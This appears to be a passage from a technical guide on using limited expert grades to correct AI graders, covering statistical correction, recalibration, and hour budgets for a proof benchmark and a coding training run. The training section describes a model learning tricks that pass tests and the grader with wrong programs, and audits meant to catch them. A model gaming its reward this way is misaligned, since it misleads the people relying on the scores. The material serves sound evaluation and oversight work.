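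Using only the AI grades would give 62% with a margin of error of 1 point. This is the smallest margin of the three, but the estimate is six points off because adding more AI grades reduces chance variation without correcting the grader's leniency.

The correction adjusts the average but not individual grades. About 800 of the 10,000 responses are still wrongly passed and about 200 wrongly failed, and nobody knows which ones. That is acceptable for a published score, but the correction doesn't help someone who wants to select one good proof or a student who wants the right mark.

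### What can go wrong with the sample

The method treats the human grades as correct. If the experts habitually miss the same flaws as the AI, the corrected average will be too high by the share of responses with those flaws. The experts should grade the sample before they see the AI's verdicts, because copying them would make the correction too small.

The sample must be random. Grades that experts reviewed because they looked doubtful are wrong far more often than usual, so adding them to the sample would distort the correction. The team can still use them by treating the doubtful grades as a separate group, estimating each group's average, and weighting that average by the group's share of all responses.

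A poor grader makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If the AI wrongly passes 25% of responses and wrongly fails 20%, the margin with the same 400 expert grades is 6.6 points, wider than the 4.9 from the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the AI grades. For the poor grader, the best weight is about 0.07, which brings the margin back to 4.9 points. For the better grader, it is about 0.79, which narrows the margin from 3.2 to 3.0.

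The correction removes bias only if the team doesn't also use the sample to improve the grader. If a team rewrites the prompt until the AI agrees with the experts on these 400 responses, the measured error will be smaller than the error on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. The team can set some labelled responses aside for improving the grader and use the rest for the correction, but this leaves fewer responses for each. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a correction that allows one labelled set to be used for both purposes and gives more precise results than splitting the set.

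Comparing models takes many more human grades because some graders favour certain models, so each model needs its own correction. If the 10,000 responses come from ten models and the experts grade 40 from each, the margin of error for each model is about 10 points, which is too wide to rank models that perform similarly.

It is tempting to measure the grader's error rates once and apply them to every later model. In the example, the experts failed 44% of the responses. The AI wrongly passed 8 of those 44 percentage points, a false positive rate of 18.2%, and wrongly failed 2 of the other 56, a false negative rate of 3.6%. The correct share then follows from the AI's pass rate:

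(0.62 − 0.182) / (1 − 0.182 − 0.036) = 0.56

If the AI grader passes 40% of a new model's responses, the same formula gives 28% without any new human grades. But this estimate is valid only if the grader's error rates stay the same. They often rise for stronger models, so each new model needs at least a small human-graded sample of its own.

Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate their method on data from fields such as proteomics and astronomy. The same formula applies to both proofs and programs, whether the grades are verdicts or scores from 0 to 7. How much the method helps depends on how closely the AI's grades follow the experts'.

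### Recalibrating the grader from human labels

A team can also use human labels to change the grades, either by retraining the grader on them, as Habibullah and colleagues did with about 3,900 marked exam answers, or by adjusting the grader's output. Adjusting the output takes far fewer labels and works on commercial models that the team cannot retrain.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a method of adjustment called Bridge. It assumes that human and AI grades both depend on one underlying measure of quality, and that the AI's version of it is stretched or shifted in regular ways:

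AI's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ × features of the response

The features are things that might sway the grader, such as length or formatting. To fit the model, the researchers get the probability that the AI grader assigns to each grade, either directly or by running the grader many times. They convert these probabilities into underlying scores, then use the human labels to estimate β, γ and the points at which people move from one grade to the next.

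Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gives a response an 80% chance of deserving a pass, which is log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The human labels might show that these log-odds should be halved to correct for overconfidence, then lowered by 0.3 for general leniency and by another 0.4 for long responses. A short response would then have log-odds of 1.39/2 − 0.3 = 0.39, or a 60% chance of a pass. A long one would have log-odds of about 0, or a 50% chance. The team can then escalate both responses, which it might have accepted at 80%.

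Bridge brought the grades of six AI graders closer to human grades, and some improvement remained when the researchers left out the features. The tests used BigGen Bench, a varied collection of writing tasks, and chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, so they don't show how well Bridge would work on olympiad proofs.

Bridge can correct only patterns that its features capture. If a wrong proof and a correct one have the same length, format and AI score, Bridge gives them the same new score. Without any features, it keeps responses in the order of the AI's underlying scores, so it can improve a pass mark but not the choice of the best response.

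A team needs to know what kind of error it has before adjusting anything. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates several kinds with a regression that predicts each score from the grader, the model that wrote the response, and the question, and treats the remaining variation as noise. A general difference between the AI and the human grader shows leniency or harshness. A difference that appears only for certain models shows favouritism, and one that appears only for certain questions may point to an unclear marking scheme.

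A team can correct general leniency with one adjustment but must correct favouritism separately for each model. Noise largely averages out over many grades, but no adjustment can remove it from a single grade. The regression is Bayesian, so it also gives a range of plausible values for each effect. With only a few dozen human labels, that range may be too wide to tell favouritism from chance. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated scores, which provide no evidence about real graders.

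Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which researchers used a labelled set to estimate the error rates of several reward models, corrected the training rewards for those errors, and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics. In a study of code quality, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 test cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The researchers judged AI graders against all 54 scores and labels, and they acknowledge that their agreement figures mostly measure agreement with another model. If the calibrated model and the graders are lenient in the same way, these figures will not reveal it.

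### A hundred hours for a benchmark

How to combine the four uses depends on what the grades are for. Suppose a benchmark has 100 proof problems, each with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Four models attempt each problem ten times, which makes 4,000 proofs. The team wants to publish a pass rate for each model and has 100 expert hours. Grading a proof takes ten minutes, and checking a reference and scheme takes 15. This is one reasonable plan:

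| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check every reference and marking scheme | 100 problems | 25 |
| Have two experts grade the same proofs | 30 proofs | 10 |
| Re-grade a random sample | 300 proofs, 75 per model | 50 |
| Review selected grades | 90 proofs | 15 |

Checking the references comes first because a mistake in one would also mislead the experts who grade the sample. The AI and the experts would then agree on wrong verdicts, and the correction would not fix them. Spending those 25 hours on the sample instead would reduce each model's margin of error only from about 7.7 points to 6.6, while each wrong reference could make 40 verdicts wrong.

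The double grading shows where the marking schemes are unclear while the team can still revise them. Thirty proofs give only a rough estimate of how often the experts disagree, but the first few disputes will often reveal a vague rule. The team should finish these revisions and run the AI grader on everything before drawing the random sample.

If the error rates are the same as in the earlier example, each model's corrected pass rate will have a margin of about 7.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the 75 human grades alone. This assumes that the proofs are independent, but ten attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin for a model's pass rate on new problems is wider. The difference between two models has a margin of about 11 points, so a five-point lead is not enough to claim that one is better. If only the top two models matter, the experts can take most of the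 sample from those two.

The last 15 hours go first to individual grades that people will quote. If only one proof of a difficult problem passed, a claim that AI has solved the problem depends on that grade, so an expert should read the proof even if the grader was confident. The rest of the time can go to proofs on which repeated runs of the grader disagree. The team corrects these grades in the published data but keeps them out of the random sample.

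A benchmark with short final answers would need a different split. A good AI grader compares answers with a key almost perfectly, so most of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the key. The experts should spend nearly all their time checking the key, starting with problems where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key's.

### A hundred hours for a training run

Correcting the average has no effect on training. In the earlier example, the correction would subtract 0.06 from every reward, and the training algorithm would cancel this by subtracting the group's average. Training depends on which responses earn the reward, and on whether the model can learn to earn it with wrong responses.

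Suppose a team trains a model for 600 steps on 4,000 coding problems. A program earns the reward if it passes the tests and an AI grader then accepts it. An expert needs 30 minutes to repair a set of tests and 10 minutes to judge a program.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the worst tests before training | 80 problems | 40 |
| Measure and adjust the AI grader before training | 120 programs | 20 |
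| Audit accepted programs during training | 180 programs | 30 |
| Investigate suspicious changes | 60 programs | 10 |

The experts can repair the tests for only 2% of the problems, so they have to choose those problems carefully. To find candidates, the team can run the starting model several times on each problem and look for tests that accept programs whose outputs contradict one another. Gupta and Joshi describe a training experiment without trusted references in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. The setting is different, but the result supports choosing carefully here too.

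The 120 labelled programs should come from the model the team is about to train, because error rates measured on another model may not apply. The labels also help the team decide whether the grader is good enough to use. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the grader is right about 90% of the 120 programs, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a very poor grader. A team that uses some of the labels to adjust the grader should keep the rest for testing it.

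During training, the experts read 15 accepted programs every 50 steps. They choose these at random because the AI grader usually passes a trick the model has learned with high confidence. If the trick accounts for 30% of accepted programs, a sample of 15 will miss it 0.5% of the time. If it accounts for 10%, one audit will miss it 21% of the time, and two in a row will both miss it 4% of the time. Audits of this size are likely to miss a rare trick.

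Experts can't correct the rewards during training. In the experiments with planted faults, preventing a collapse required using a perfect checker every two steps, which no human team could match. When an audit finds a trick, the team should instead stop the run, repair the tests or the grader, and restart from a version of the model saved before the trick spread.

The last ten hours are for investigating anything odd that appears between audits, such as a sudden rise in reward or a drop in program length. If nothing odd appears, the experts can grade 60 of the final model's programs, including some that the grader rejected, and compare the error rates with those from before training.
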